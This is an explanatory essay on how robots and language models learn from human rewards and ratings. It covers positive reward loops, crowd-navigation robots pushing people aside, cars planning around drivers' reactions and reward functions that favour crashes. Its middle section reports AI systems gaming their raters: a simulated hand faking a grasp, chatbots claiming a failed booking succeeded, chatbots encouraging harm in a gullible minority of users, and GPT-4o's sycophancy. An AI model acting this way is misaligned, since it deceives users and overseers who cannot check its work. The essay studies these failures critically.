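People praise more than they scold, even when the learner is doing badly. In Sophie's Kitchen, a study by Andrea Thomaz and Cynthia Breazeal, people used rewards to teach a simulated robot to bake a cake. Knox and Stone report in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* that 16 of the 18 trainers gave more positive than negative rewards in the first quarter of the session, when the robot was generally at its worst. They found the same pattern in 45 of 46 people who had taught programs to play Tetris or to drive a simulated car up a hill, and the other person gave equal amounts. Eight of the Tetris programs could not clear even ten lines a game, but their trainers still mostly praised them.

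Thomaz and Breazeal also found that people gave rewards to encourage an action they hoped would come next. A learning program normally credits a reward to something it has already done. So if someone praises a robot as it approaches the mixing bowl, hoping that it will pick up the spoon, the program credits the praise to the approach, and the robot may learn to stand near bowls.

A trainer's silence is ambiguous too. If correct and wrong actions are equally common, and a trainer praises nine out of ten correct actions but scolds only one out of ten wrong ones, then 90 percent of the actions that meet with silence are wrong. For a trainer with the opposite habits, 90 percent of them are right. An ordinary algorithm treats both silences as a reward of zero. Peng and colleagues' program instead infers each trainer's style from situations in which it already knows the right action. When 30 online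 workers trained a virtual dog to follow commands such as taking a blue chair to the purple room, the dog learned the right behaviour in 90 percent of the tasks.

People also judge an action against what they have come to expect. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, asked online workers to train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without walking on certain squares. In the first two rounds, a dog either walked straight across the forbidden squares ("bad"), took a long but permitted route ("alright") or took the best route ("good"). In the third round, every dog took the "alright" route. The workers rated its first step on a scale from −50 to 50:

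| Dog's behaviour in the first two rounds | Average rating of the same step |
|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 |
| Alright | −18.3 |
| Good | −10.8 |

MacGlashan and colleagues suggest treating such feedback as an estimate of the action's advantage over the learner's usual behaviour. If the three routes are worth 2, 6 and 10 points, the "alright" route has an advantage of +4 for a dog that usually takes the bad route and −4 for one that usually takes the best. This explains why people praised the first dog and scolded the second. But they also scolded the dog that had been "alright" all along, for which the advantage is zero. They seem to have been annoyed that it wasn't improving, which the formula doesn't account for.

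The timing of feedback is also a problem on a physical robot. MacGlashan and colleagues put people's reaction time at 0.2 to 0.8 seconds. Their TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera, chose an action every 33 milliseconds, so it could take 6 to 24 more actions before the trainer's feedback arrived. To account for this delay, they credited feedback to the action the robot had taken six steps earlier and to some of the actions before that.

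With their algorithm, COACH, the TurtleBot learned each of five behaviours in under two minutes, including following a ball and backing away from it. One of the researchers did all the training, so this is weak evidence of what a family would achieve. An older algorithm, TAMER, gave a more worrying result. The researchers used many quick rewards to teach the robot to stay still near a ball, and then taught it to move forward near a cylinder. When both objects were present, it correctly stayed still, but after they rewarded it once for this, it drove forward.

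This happened because TAMER treats a reward as a measurement of how good an action is. To illustrate with made-up numbers, ten quick presses might have taught the robot that staying was worth 10, when moving forward was worth 5. A single press would then have counted as evidence that staying was worth only 1. Once the estimate for staying fell below 5, the robot would have rated moving forward as the better choice. The researchers set up this situation to expose the flaw, but a physical robot did learn the opposite of what its trainer meant. COACH avoids this problem because any reward for staying makes staying more likely. It can also be unclear what a person means by pushing or steering a robot.

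### A robot that never finishes

Too much praise can stop a robot from ever completing its job. Imagine a robot five steps from a goal. Its trainer gives +1 for every step towards the goal and −0.5 for every step away, and the rewards end when it arrives. With discount factor $\gamma$, walking straight there is worth

$$1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\gamma^3+\gamma^4$$

while stepping forward and back for ever is worth

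$$1-0.5\gamma+\gamma^2-0.5\gamma^3+\cdots=\frac{1-0.5\gamma}{1-\gamma^2}$$

With a discount factor of 0.9, finishing is worth 4.10 and pacing is worth 2.89. With a factor of 0.99, finishing is worth 4.90 and pacing is worth 25.4, so a robot that maximises its reward will never arrive.

A discount factor of 0.9 is still too high to be safe, because the comparison changes as the robot gets closer to the goal. One step away, finishing is worth only 1, because no more rewards follow. Turning back and pacing is worth $(\gamma-0.5)/(1-\gamma^2)$, or 2.11. The best plan at 0.9 is therefore to walk almost all the way and then pace beside the goal. With these rewards, the robot reliably finishes only if the discount factor is below about 0.82.

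| Discount factor | Five steps away: finish | Five steps away: pace for ever | One step away: finish | One step away: turn back and pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.77 | 1.27 | 1 | 0.39 |
| 0.9 | 4.10 | 2.89 | 1 | 2.11 |
| 0.99 | 4.90 | 25.4 | 1 | 24.6 |

Knox and Stone call this the problem of positive circuits. They took models of the rewards that 19 people had given while teaching the simulated car, and trained new cars to maximise those rewards under various discount factors. With a factor of 1, all 19 models led to the worst possible performance, and with 0.99, 18 did. They watched cars trained on five of the models with a factor of 1, and all were going round in circles. The cars that performed worst also collected the most predicted reward, so an engineer who looked only at the reward would have picked the worst ones.

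Those 19 people had taught a program that maximised only immediate reward, and they might have behaved differently with one that also counted future reward. So Knox and Stone ran a second experiment, in which 42 people taught a simulated robot to cross a small maze, each with one of five discount factors. Success fell steadily as the factor rose. The difference between 0 and 0.9 was statistically significant, but the difference between 0 and 0.7 was not, which is unsurprising with only seven to ten people in each group. Of the 42 reward models, 35 contained at least one loop that the robot could repeat for a net gain in reward. Half of the people who had mostly punished the robot still produced a model with such a loop.

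A tidying robot might get +1 for each toy it puts in the box and −0.5 for each toy it takes out. A parent would soon notice it taking toys out and putting them back, but a less obvious loop, such as wiping a clean table, could go on much longer.

### What the remedies cost

Maximising only the immediate reward, with a discount factor of 0, removes the loop. A step towards the goal counts as +1 and a step away as −0.5, whatever comes later. Earlier developers had mostly favoured low discount factors, apparently without noticing the pattern. *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2014) reports that Cobot's was 0.7. The drawback of using only the immediate reward is that the trainer has to teach the route instead of the goal. If someone moves a sofa into the way, a robot that has learned only which steps earn praise can't work out a detour, because it doesn't know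 the goal.

Harsher punishment also works in the example. If a step away loses 1 point instead of 0.5, the robot no longer gains by turning back at the last step. But the trainer would have to keep this balance for every loop the robot could find, which Knox and Stone think may be very unnatural for people. A bonus for finishing is easier to give, but if a good step earns 1 point, the bonus would have to be more than 23.6 points with a discount factor of 0.99, and no bonus would be large enough with a factor of 1.

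Knox and Stone's more promising idea is to treat the job as never-ending, so that a new attempt begins as soon as the robot reaches the goal. With a factor of 0.99, a robot that keeps finishing then earns +1 at every step for ever, which is worth 100, while pacing is still worth only 25.4. In simple simulated tasks, robots learned successfully from people this way while looking far ahead. The problem returned when the program updated its estimates mostly for situations close to the robot's current one, as it would probably have to do if there were too many possible situations to check. The idea also suits a maze better than a home, where someone would have to empty the toy box before each new attempt.

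COACH doesn't add up future praise. It treats feedback as a comment on the action and strengthens or weakens that action directly. Its mathematical guarantee holds only if people's feedback matches the advantage, and the scolding of the dog that was "alright" all along suggests that it doesn't always. Even when the feedback does match, the guarantee is only that COACH will reach a policy that small changes can't improve, which may not be the best one.

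### Looking good to the judge

A robot can also earn approval by only appearing to do its job, if its trainers can't see what it actually did. For *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Paul Christiano and colleagues asked people to compare pairs of short video clips, trained a network to predict which clip people would prefer, and used its predictions as the reward. OpenAI's announcement of the work described a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding it.

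The robot could learn to fool people without any idea of deceiving them. Suppose that, early in training, it succeeds in 30 percent of its attempts to grasp an object but can get its hand in front of the object 90 percent of the time. If both look the same on video, people will approve of the second behaviour three times as often, and training will favour it. Once somebody had noticed this illusion, the researchers added thick white lines to the scene to make depth easier to judge, but this fixed only that one illusion.

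Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, found similar behaviour in chatbots. They repeatedly trained language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed. Users couldn't see the tool and tended to give a bad rating when the chatbot mentioned the error. After training, the chatbot claimed that the booking had succeeded.

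In another setting, users talked about temptations such as drugs or theft. The researchers made 2 percent of these users "gameable", meaning that they could reward harmful encouragement with a good rating, and gave them background descriptions that suggested they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The trained model encouraged harmful behaviour in these users and gave the other 98 percent appropriate advice. According to Williams and colleagues, the model also learned to do this when the descriptions did not say that the users were gullible.

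A model can learn to treat gameable users differently even when they make up only 2 percent of users. Suppose honest advice gets an average rating of 0.9 from independent users and 0.3 from gameable ones, while encouragement gets 0.2 and 0.9 respectively. Being honest with everybody then averages 0.888, encouraging everybody averages 0.214, and encouraging only the gameable users averages 0.9. The gain over honesty is only 0.012, but training can still produce this behaviour if something in the conversation distinguishes the two groups. A test that lacks those cues will miss the problem. On standard tests for flattery and toxic language, the model trained with 2 percent gameable users scored about the same as before training.

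Safeguards helped only partly. When the researchers used another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the booking chatbot stopped lying about success but learned to talk users out of the trip, for example by raising doubts about the weather, which was harder for the filter to detect. In the setting about temptations, mixing in ordinary safety examples improved the model's scores on the standard tests but barely reduced the harm, even when those examples made up 75 percent of the training data.

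Reading the models' written reasoning would not have reliably exposed them either. This reasoning almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, though it is unclear how well such text reflects what produces a model's answers.

The main weakness of these experiments is that no real person gave feedback. Williams and colleagues call one of their other settings unrealistic, and the models were small even for 2024. The results show that a chatbot can learn to identify and exploit a recognisable minority of users if one exists, but not how many people would reward a chatbot for encouraging them to steal.

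On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. It began withdrawing the update three days later because it had made the model too agreeable. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been keeping flattery in check. Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the measured results and a trial with a small number of users looked good.

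This supports the concern about user approval, but it doesn't show that the new ratings caused the flattery. OpenAI had made several changes at once and did not publish a comparison with a version that lacked only those ratings. The model also flattered users in general, which is milder than deceiving a vulnerable minority.

### From chatbots to robots

The lesson from text applies most directly to robots that report on their own work. "I have cleaned under the bed" is much like "your ticket is booked", since the user probably won't check and will be less pleased to hear that the robot got stuck. If the maker trains the robot on the user's reaction to the report, false reports can earn better ratings than honest ones. The robot only has to change what it says, so the difficulty of learning new movements doesn't prevent it from learning to report falsely.

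Targeting could also be easier for a robot than for a chatbot. A household robot meets the same few people every day, and its cameras may show who is confused, lonely or unable to bend down and check the floor. Separate policies for each user stopped User M from imposing roll calls on everybody else, but they would make targeting worse. Williams and colleagues expect harmful personalisation to increase if each user has their own version of a model. A maker would have to choose between limiting one user's influence over others and limiting what the robot can learn about one user's weaknesses.

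However, robots get far less feedback. Williams and colleagues prepared about 128,000 openings for their simulated conversations, whereas Physical Intelligence's T-shirt experiment used 600 attempts per round. If 2 percent of those attempts had involved a vulnerable person, each round would have included only 12 such attempts. Pooling data from a large fleet or training in simulation would reduce this difference. Physical work also leaves evidence. If a robot lies about having cleaned a floor, the floor stays dirty and the user may eventually find out, although a low rating a week later is hard to connect to the lie.

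It also matters who gives the ratings. In recent work by Physical Intelligence and AgiBot, the reward depends on whether an attempt succeeded, not on how much a customer liked it. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually has no information about the paid raters who will judge it, so it can't adapt to their individual weaknesses. This is a good reason to keep customers' ratings out of a robot's reward. Doing so also makes it harder for people to mislead the robot on purpose, but it doesn't prevent illusions like the false grasp, which would fool any rater who saw the same video.

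There seems to be no published case of a physical household robot that learned to deceive the people who rate it. The grasping hand was simulated, the chatbots had no bodies, and the TurtleBot misunderstood praise but didn't mislead anybody. A useful test would be to let a physical robot report on jobs that its users can't easily check, train it on their ratings, and compare its reports with an independent record of what it did.

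Makers could also reduce the problem by giving raters better information. A second camera would have exposed the false grasp, and a sensor in the dustbin could confirm that the robot had collected dust. But with more cameras, strangers may see more of the home. Asking for the rating a day later would give the user time to look under the bed, but by then the robot may have done dozens of other jobs, and a single thumbs-down would not show which one had gone wrong.

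## Do robots learn to make people give way?

A robot that earns more reward for arriving sooner may do best by taking a route through a crowd that people clear for it. Researchers who train robots to move through crowds have known about this risk for years, and many deal with it by making the robot invisible to simulated pedestrians.

In *Decentralized Structural-RNN for Robot Crowd Navigation with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Chang and colleagues (2020) trained a robot's policy among simulated pedestrians who avoided each other but not the robot. The researchers explain that if the pedestrians had also avoided the robot, the policy might have become "extremely aggressive" and earned a high reward by forcing everyone to yield.

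Their reward could teach a robot to make people give way. The robot gets 10 points for reaching its goal and 2 points for each metre of progress towards it. It loses 20 points for a collision and a little for coming within 25 centimetres of someone. If a pedestrian jumps aside when the robot is 30 centimetres away, the robot loses nothing. With a discount factor below 1, it gains because it gets the 10 points sooner.

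Later work kept the robot invisible. Liu, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *Intention Aware Robot Crowd Navigation with Attention-Based Interaction Graph*, also added a penalty for blocking where people are about to walk. The robot loses 10 points for being where someone will probably be in one time step, 5 points for two steps, and so on. The penalty applies whether or not the person then stops in time, so it discourages cutting people off as well as hitting them. Zhou and Garcke (2024), in *Learning Crowd Behaviors in Navigation with Attention-based Spatial-Temporal Graphs*, made the robot invisible for much the same reason. They feared that it would otherwise head too directly for its goal and get too close to people.

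*Structured Graph Network for Constrained Robot Crowd Navigation with Low Fidelity Simulation* (Liu, Hong and colleagues, 2024) used a compromise in which 80 percent of the pedestrians ignored the robot and 20 percent reacted to it. The researchers wanted enough responsive people to resemble a real crowd, but too few for the robot to benefit from forcing its way through. *Diffusion Policies for Short-Horizon Planning in Robot Crowd Navigation* (Li and Garcke, August 2026) still used a crowd of 20 people who all ignored the robot.

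All five papers cite aggression as a reason for a design choice, but none reports observing it. Simulations in which people never yield can't show how aggressively a robot would behave towards people who do. Experiments on the 2024 compromise could have provided some evidence, but they compared different networks rather than crowds with different proportions of responsive people.

### When pushing ahead pays

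Suppose that pushing ahead saves a robot 2 units of reward if the other person yields, that a collision costs 1,000, and that people yield with probability $p$. The expected gain from pushing ahead rather than waiting is

$$2p-1000(1-p)$$

| Probability that the person yields | Expected gain from pushing ahead |
|---|---|
| 1 | +2 |
| 0.999 | +1 |
| 0.99 | −8 |
| 0.98 | −18 |
| 0.2 | −800 |
| 0 | −1,000 |

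A robot trained where everyone always yields will learn to push ahead, because that is always the better choice there. It will then do badly on a street where one person in 50 is looking at a phone and doesn't yield. At that rate ($p=0.98$), the average collision penalty is 20 units per attempt, ten times what the robot could save by pushing ahead. Pushing ahead is worthwhile only when $p$ is above about 0.998.

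The break-even point also depends on the collision penalty. If the penalty were only 20 units, as in Liu and colleagues' reward function, the robot would gain on average by pushing ahead whenever people gave way more than about 91 percent of the time.

Practice around real people might not correct the habit. At $p=0.99$, the robot loses an average of 8 units per push, but there is a 37 percent chance that 100 pushes in a row cause no collision. In that case, the training data would contain 200 units of savings and no losses.

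When 20 percent of people in a mixed crowd respond, pushing ahead is a very bad strategy on average, but it may still work against particular people. A robot gains by pushing if it can recognise that someone has already slowed down and is 99.9 percent likely to yield. It would then push the most timid people the most, much as the chatbots in Williams and colleagues' experiments singled out the users who would reward bad advice.

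### What people who never yield teach

A robot trained with pedestrians who never yield learns the opposite. Because $p$ is 0 for these pedestrians, it learns to always wait or go round, even where real people would happily make room, and it can get stuck.

If four people, each half a metre wide, walk side by side and evenly spaced down a corridor 3 metres wide, they leave five gaps of 20 centimetres. A robot 35 centimetres wide can't fit through any of them. If it treats everyone's path as fixed, it will find no safe route and stop. Roboticists call this the freezing robot problem, and usually cite *Unfreezing the Robot*, a 2010 paper by Trautman and Krause. As Liu and colleagues point out, a path usually exists, but the planner rules it out. In the corridor, the robot would have a gap of half a metre if the two people in the middle each moved 15 centimetres outwards.

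Training with unresponsive people doesn't always make a robot freeze. In simulated crowds of 10 to 20 people, the policy from 2020 took about 14 to 16 seconds to reach its goal, compared with 16 to 20 seconds for ORCA, a standard rule-based method of avoiding collisions.

But such results may overstate the robots' ability, because robots can often go around simulated crowds. Li and Garcke found that robots in a popular simulator were leaving the square and going around the crowd. A version of the policy that Liu and colleagues had published in 2022 did this in 16.1 percent of its successful attempts. When Li and Garcke counted leaving the square as a collision and retrained the policy, its success rate was about 74.5 percent, compared with the 87 percent originally reported.

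ORCA, which does not learn, left the square in 31.8 percent of its successful attempts, so a robot can apparently drift out of bounds without having learned to, just by steering away from people. It would not have room to do this in a hospital corridor.

### Has anyone measured the pushing?

The best-documented effect is that robots come to depend on people getting out of the way. *Towards Generalizable Safety in Crowd Navigation via Conformal Uncertainty Handling* (2025) compares two versions of a policy, one trained among simulated people who avoided the robot and the other among people who ignored it. In a crowd that ignored the robot, the version trained among people who avoided it succeeded in 50.48 percent of attempts, and the other version succeeded in 96.93 percent. *SoNIC* (2024) reports a similar comparison in a crowd that avoided the robot, where both versions succeeded about 99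 percent of the time.

Training with unresponsive people made the robot far more reliable with almost no drop in success, which is a strong argument for training this way. But the first version may have failed simply because it had never needed to learn how to dodge, so the result isn't evidence that it made people give way. To show that a robot makes people give way, researchers would have to record how much people changed course because of it.

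Agrawal, Dengler and Bennewitz (2024), in *Evaluating Robot Influence on Pedestrian Behavior Models for Crowd Simulation and Benchmarking*, came closer to doing this. They used recordings of real people to fit a model of how pedestrians react to a robot, then ran each simulated scene twice, once with pedestrians who reacted to the robot and once with pedestrians who didn't. To measure how far the robot diverted each pedestrian, they calculated the Fréchet distance between the pedestrian's two paths. This is the length of the shortest leash that would let a person walk one path while a dog walks the other, with neither turning back.

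They trained two policies by reinforcement learning among these responsive pedestrians and penalised only one policy for diverting people. They also tested two conventional planners. The dynamic window approach repeatedly picks the best safe speed and direction, and the velocity obstacles method rules out any velocity that would lead to a collision. The table gives the average diversion in metres.

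| Scene | Learned, with penalty | Learned, no penalty | Dynamic window | Velocity obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking along with or against the flow | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Crossing streams of people | 1.25 | 1.32 | 1.57 | 1.29 |
| Cutting across the flow | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Starting inside a closing circle | 4.72 | 4.43 | 5.67 | 4.38 |
| Passing through a standing crowd | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.79 |

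The policy trained without the penalty diverted people about as much as the conventional planners did, and sometimes less, which suggests that training among responsive people does not reliably teach robots to make people give way. Adding the penalty reduced the diversion by around a tenth in the first and last scenes, the only two in which the researchers call their policy's advantage significant. In the closing circle scene, the penalised policy did slightly worse than the one without the penalty.

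This is fairly weak evidence against the most alarming version of the worry. The robot could travel at no more than half a metre per second, which limited its ability to charge at anyone. When a robot was nearby, the pedestrian model's predictions of people's positions were also off by 0.59 metres on average, which is more than most of the differences in the table. Agrawal and colleagues modelled only people who move away from robots, although some real people come closer out of curiosity.

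An older comparison suggests the same thing. *Crowd-Robot Interaction* (2018) tested learned policies with the robot visible to the simulated crowd and with it invisible, and found similar results. Its measures included how much of the time the robot was uncomfortably close to people, but that measure doesn't show who moved aside.

Some tests have involved real pedestrians. Liu and colleagues ran their 2024 policy on a TurtleBot in a university building. The robot reached its goals without collisions whether people reacted to it or ignored it, but failed when they deliberately blocked its path. The researchers did not count how often people gave way, and a robot this small and slow can't put much pressure on anyone. They also warn that the policy is too closely fitted to the behaviour of simulated people. Researchers can't rerun a real crowd with a different policy, but they could switch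 a building's robots between two policies at random each hour and compare how people walked.

### Cars that plan around people's reactions

A machine can also push people aside without having learned to do so, if its software predicts how they will react and plans accordingly. Sadigh and colleagues (2016) set this out for self-driving cars in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*. In the notation of Lazar, Chandrasekher and colleagues (2018), in *Maximizing Road Capacity Using Cars that Influence People*, which builds on that work, the car chooses

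$$u_A^*=\arg\max_{u_A} R_A\big(x,\,u_A,\,u_H^*(x,u_A)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the situation on the road, $u_A$ is a possible sequence of actions by the car, and $R_A$ is the car's reward. The important part is $u_H^*(x,u_A)$, which is what the human driver will do in response. The software works this out by assuming that the driver maximises a reward of their own:

$$u_H^*(x,u_A)=\arg\max_{u_H} R_H(x,\,u_A,\,u_H)$$

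Suppose the car is trying to merge into a small gap. If its planner assumes that the driver behind will keep the same speed, it will predict a crash and wait. A planner that uses these equations predicts that the driver will brake if the car cuts in, so it treats the gap as big enough. Engineers usually estimate $R_H$ from recordings of human driving, so the prediction is learned, but the decision to take advantage of it follows from the reward they gave the car.

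Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018), in *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, observe that cars planned in this way cut people off and inch forward at junctions to go first. They think this is sometimes good behaviour but wouldn't want to see it all the time. Their remedy is to add a cost for inconveniencing the other driver. The car then minimises

$$C_{\text{self}}+\lambda\,\max\{0,\;C_H-C_H^{\text{alt}}\}$$

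where $C_{\text{self}}$ is the car's own cost, $C_H$ is the other driver's cost given what the car does, $C_H^{\text{alt}}$ is what that driver's cost would have been in some better alternative, and $\lambda$ sets how much courtesy matters. The car gets no bonus for leaving the driver better off than in the alternative.

As a made-up example, suppose the car's own cost is 2 for cutting in and 5 for waiting. Cutting in raises the other driver's cost from 1 to 5, so the inconvenience is 4. The car's total is then $2+4\lambda$ for cutting in and 5 for waiting. A car with $\lambda=0.5$ still cuts in, while one with $\lambda=1$ waits, because the two totals are equal at $\lambda=0.75$.

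The simulations in *Courteous Autonomous Cars* show the same pattern. At a speed equivalent to about 31 km/h on a full-sized road, the selfish car merged just in front of the human driver, who had to brake. As $\lambda$ rose, the car left a larger gap, until the driver could maintain their speed. At about 32 km/h, the selfish car sped up to merge in front, while the courteous one slowed down and merged behind. At a junction, the selfish car turned left across an oncoming driver and forced them to brake, while the courteous one waited for the driver to pass.

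The alternative used to judge a car's courtesy affects who gets priority. In one scene, a human driver wanted to turn right into the path of a self-driving car. If the alternative was a world without the self-driving car, or one where it did everything it could to help, the courteous car slowed down and let the driver go first. If the alternative was that the car carried on as before, the driver would have had to slow down anyway, so the courteous car went first. By that last standard, a car that always approaches quickly can take priority and still count as courteous.

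The extra cost also protects only the people included in it. In another scene, the car had to use the oncoming lane to pass an obstruction. With a high enough $\lambda$, it first backed up to block a third car so that the oncoming human driver could get past undisturbed. Sun and colleagues had included courtesy to that driver in the cost, but not courtesy to the third car. They concede that this behaviour may not be practical on real roads, and that being courteous to many people at once is an unsolved problem.

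Some evidence suggests that people drive courteously themselves. Sun and colleagues took 153 recordings of drivers changing lanes on a Californian motorway and used 100 to estimate what the drivers cared about, once with the courtesy term and once without. On the other 53 recordings, the version with the term came much closer to what the drivers had done. But this result doesn't settle what value engineers should give $\lambda$. A car that copied human drivers would be as courteous as they are, and Sun and colleagues doubt this is necessarily the right target.

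### The case for influencing people

Aiming for robots that have no effect on people would be a mistake. The policy that Agrawal and colleagues penalised for diverting pedestrians still diverted them by more than half a metre. A car that never relies on other drivers braking may be unable to merge in heavy traffic, which also inconveniences everyone behind it.

Lazar and colleagues go further and argue that self-driving cars should deliberately influence drivers, for everybody's benefit. Self-driving cars can follow each other closely in a group, called a platoon, but they need a longer gap behind a human driver. Suppose each car is 4 metres long, the normal gap is 30 metres, and the gap within a platoon is 11 metres. If 60 percent of cars are self-driving and they are scattered at random, each car takes up about 27.2 metres of road on average. Grouping all the self-driving cars together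 reduces this to 22.6 metres. A kilometre of lane then holds 44 cars instead of 37, an increase of about 20 percent, which is the largest gain possible with these distances. According to a standard traffic formula, 20 percent more capacity would roughly halve the delay caused by congestion.

To form platoons, the self-driving cars have to get human drivers out of the way. One method is to move in front of a driver and slow down until the driver changes lanes. Lazar and colleagues tested the scheme on a simulated two-lane road with 20 cars and achieved part of the possible gain.

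The average driver may well benefit, but the driver who gets boxed in is worse off. If the manoeuvre sets one person back 4 units and saves 100 other people 0.1 units each, the total saving is 10 units, so it looks worthwhile overall. The courtesy cost would still count the 4 units against it. I think a public authority could reasonably defend such a trade, much as it defends traffic lights, but it would be harder to justify a company's cars doing this to save their own passengers time. The drivers in these tests were simulated, and Lazar and colleagues warn that differences between real people could greatly affect the results. Someone who realises that the car in front is slowing down on purpose may not change lanes.

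### Learners that change the people around them

So far, the probability $p$ that people yield has been fixed, but people adapt. If robots keep pushing through a building's lobby, the staff may learn to stand clear, and $p$ might rise from 0.99 to 0.999. In the earlier example, this turns an average loss of 8 units per push into an average gain of 1. Pushing through was a mistake when the robots arrived, but it becomes worthwhile for them because they have changed how the staff behave.

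*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies changes in the distribution of a learner's inputs that are caused by the learner's own behaviour. Its main example is a news recommender that is scored on how well it predicts what users will click. The recommender can raise its score by predicting better or by making its users more predictable. Similarly, a system scored on people's approval could raise its score by making them easier to please.

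A learner may not pursue such an opportunity even when it exists, because its training method doesn't account for the long-term benefit. Krueger and colleagues call this a hidden incentive, and they built simple tests to find out when a learner starts to act on it. In one, a program chose between cooperating and defecting in each round of a game against its own previous move. Cooperating lowered its reward in the current round but raised it in the next. With a discount factor of 0, only the current round's reward counts, so the program should always defect.

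Some ordinary learning programs did not cooperate, but adding population-based training could change that. This method runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst 20 percent with copies of the best. A learner that happens to cooperate does better over many rounds, so it gets copied, even though no individual learner is trained to look ahead. In a simulated news service, the method made users' interests drift sooner, faster and further.

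This weakens one remedy for robots that chase future praise: setting the discount factor to 0, so that training counts only immediate reward. Suppose a company runs several versions of a delivery policy in different buildings for a month and keeps the one with the shortest average delivery time. One version pushes slightly more than the others, and by the third week people in its building have learned to jump aside. If that makes its deliveries the fastest, the company will keep it, even if it was trained with a discount factor of 0 and nobody wanted pushy robots. I know of no case where this has happened, and Krueger and colleagues experimented with toy problems and simulated users, not robots. They also designed the news service so that recommendations would change users' interests, which means it can't show how easily real people change.

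One proposed safeguard is to keep moving the learners between different copies of the environment, so that none of them stays long enough to benefit from the changes it caused. This worked in the simple tests but not in the simulated news service. A robot company could apply it by rotating its policies between buildings every day. The method assumes that what happens in one copy doesn't affect the others, which is doubtful when people move between buildings and all the robots look alike. Someone who has learned to jump out of the way of one robot will probably do the same for the next, whichever policy it is running.

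## What can go wrong while a robot practises near people?

A robot that learns by trial and error has to make mistakes, because it finds out which actions are bad by trying them. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) points out that an ordinary reinforcement learner won't avoid a catastrophic action until it has tried that action, or a similar one, and received a bad result. For example, a robot that has never pulled on a tablecloth, or anything similar, hasn't learned to avoid doing so.

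Robots also need to try some random actions to discover better ones. If a robot chooses ten actions a second and picks one in 100 at random, it makes a random movement every ten seconds on average. These movements hardly matter in an empty laboratory, but one could hurt a toddler within reach of the arm. Starting from human demonstrations helps because the robot begins with mostly sensible behaviour, but practice can still introduce dangerous behaviour that no demonstrator showed.

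A large penalty for each disaster doesn't fully solve the problem. Saunders and colleagues labelled certain outcomes in three Atari games as catastrophes. In Pong, for example, it was a catastrophe if the program's paddle went near the bottom of the screen. In two of the games, the penalty for a catastrophe was larger than anything the program could gain by causing one. The programs soon caused far fewer catastrophes, but the rate did not appear to be falling to zero in any of the three games.

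In Pong, the program probably kept attempting catastrophic actions because it forgot what it had learned. Once it avoided the forbidden zone, its recent experience no longer included the penalty, and further training could undo the lesson. Even after it had mastered the game, its probability of choosing a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and three in ten. When the researchers switched off further learning, attempted catastrophes fell from about 12 to 3 per 1,000 games, and to zero when the program also always chose its most likely action. This is an argument against letting robots keep learning around people, since further learning can erase a safe habit.

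### When the reward leaves people out

The laundry robot's reward left out the comfort of people nearby, and a driving reward can do the same. A car rewarded only for progress may learn to brake and accelerate violently, because its passengers' discomfort doesn't lower its reward. Frightening a cyclist without hitting them doesn't lower it either.

A reward function can also penalise harm too lightly. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) looked for this problem in published research on self-driving cars. For nine reward functions, they calculated the total reward for staying parked and for crashing halfway to the destination. Almost anyone would prefer the car to stay parked, but seven of the nine gave the crash a higher total.

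It's easy to design a reward that favours crashing over staying parked. Suppose a car gets 1 point per kilometre on a 10-kilometre trip and loses 4 points for a crash. Crashing halfway earns $5-4=1$ point, which is more than the 0 points it gets for staying parked.

The researchers then asked how much risk each reward function would accept. They looked for the probability $p$ of arriving safely at which driving and staying parked are worth the same:

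$$G_{\text{parked}}=p\,G_{\text{arrive}}+(1-p)\,G_{\text{crash}}$$

Here $G$ is the total reward for each outcome. If the crash penalty in the example is 50 points, arriving is worth 10 and crashing halfway is worth −45, so $p$ is about 0.82, or one crash every 50 kilometres. In this simple case, the penalty in points equals the lowest number of kilometres per crash at which the trip is still worthwhile under this reward. An engineer who wants at most one crash per million kilometres would need a penalty of a million points.

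By the researchers' rough estimate, a car could crash 2,000 times as often as a drunk American aged 16 or 17 and still be acceptable under even the most cautious of the nine reward functions. One of the nine was for a racing video game, where real-world standards don't apply. The functions also came from research papers, and car makers may use different ones. Still, the gap in crash rates is too large for small errors in the estimates to close.

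Low penalties are practical early in training, when a car drives so badly that a realistic penalty may teach it not to move at all. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a better policy, or with a low penalty that is raised to its proper level as the car improves.

All eight research teams that explained how they chose their rewards had adjusted them by trial and error until the car drove acceptably. With this method, a team will notice if the car crashes constantly, but probably not if it passes cyclists slightly too closely, because that rarely causes a crash during a short test.

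### Putting a limit on harm

Instead of deciding how many folded shirts an injury is worth, engineers can set a separate limit on harm. In constrained reinforcement learning, the policy $\pi$ should solve

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t r_t\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t c_t\Big]\le d$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $c_t$ is the safety cost at that step, $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $d$ is the limit. The symbol $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ means the average over many attempts.

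The limit applies to an average, so it doesn't rule out harm in any particular attempt. If each injury counts as 1, $d=0.01$ and there is no discounting, a policy can injure someone once in every 100 attempts and still meet the limit. At ten attempts a day, that is one injury every ten days. A policy that injures ten people in one of every 1,000 attempts also meets the limit.

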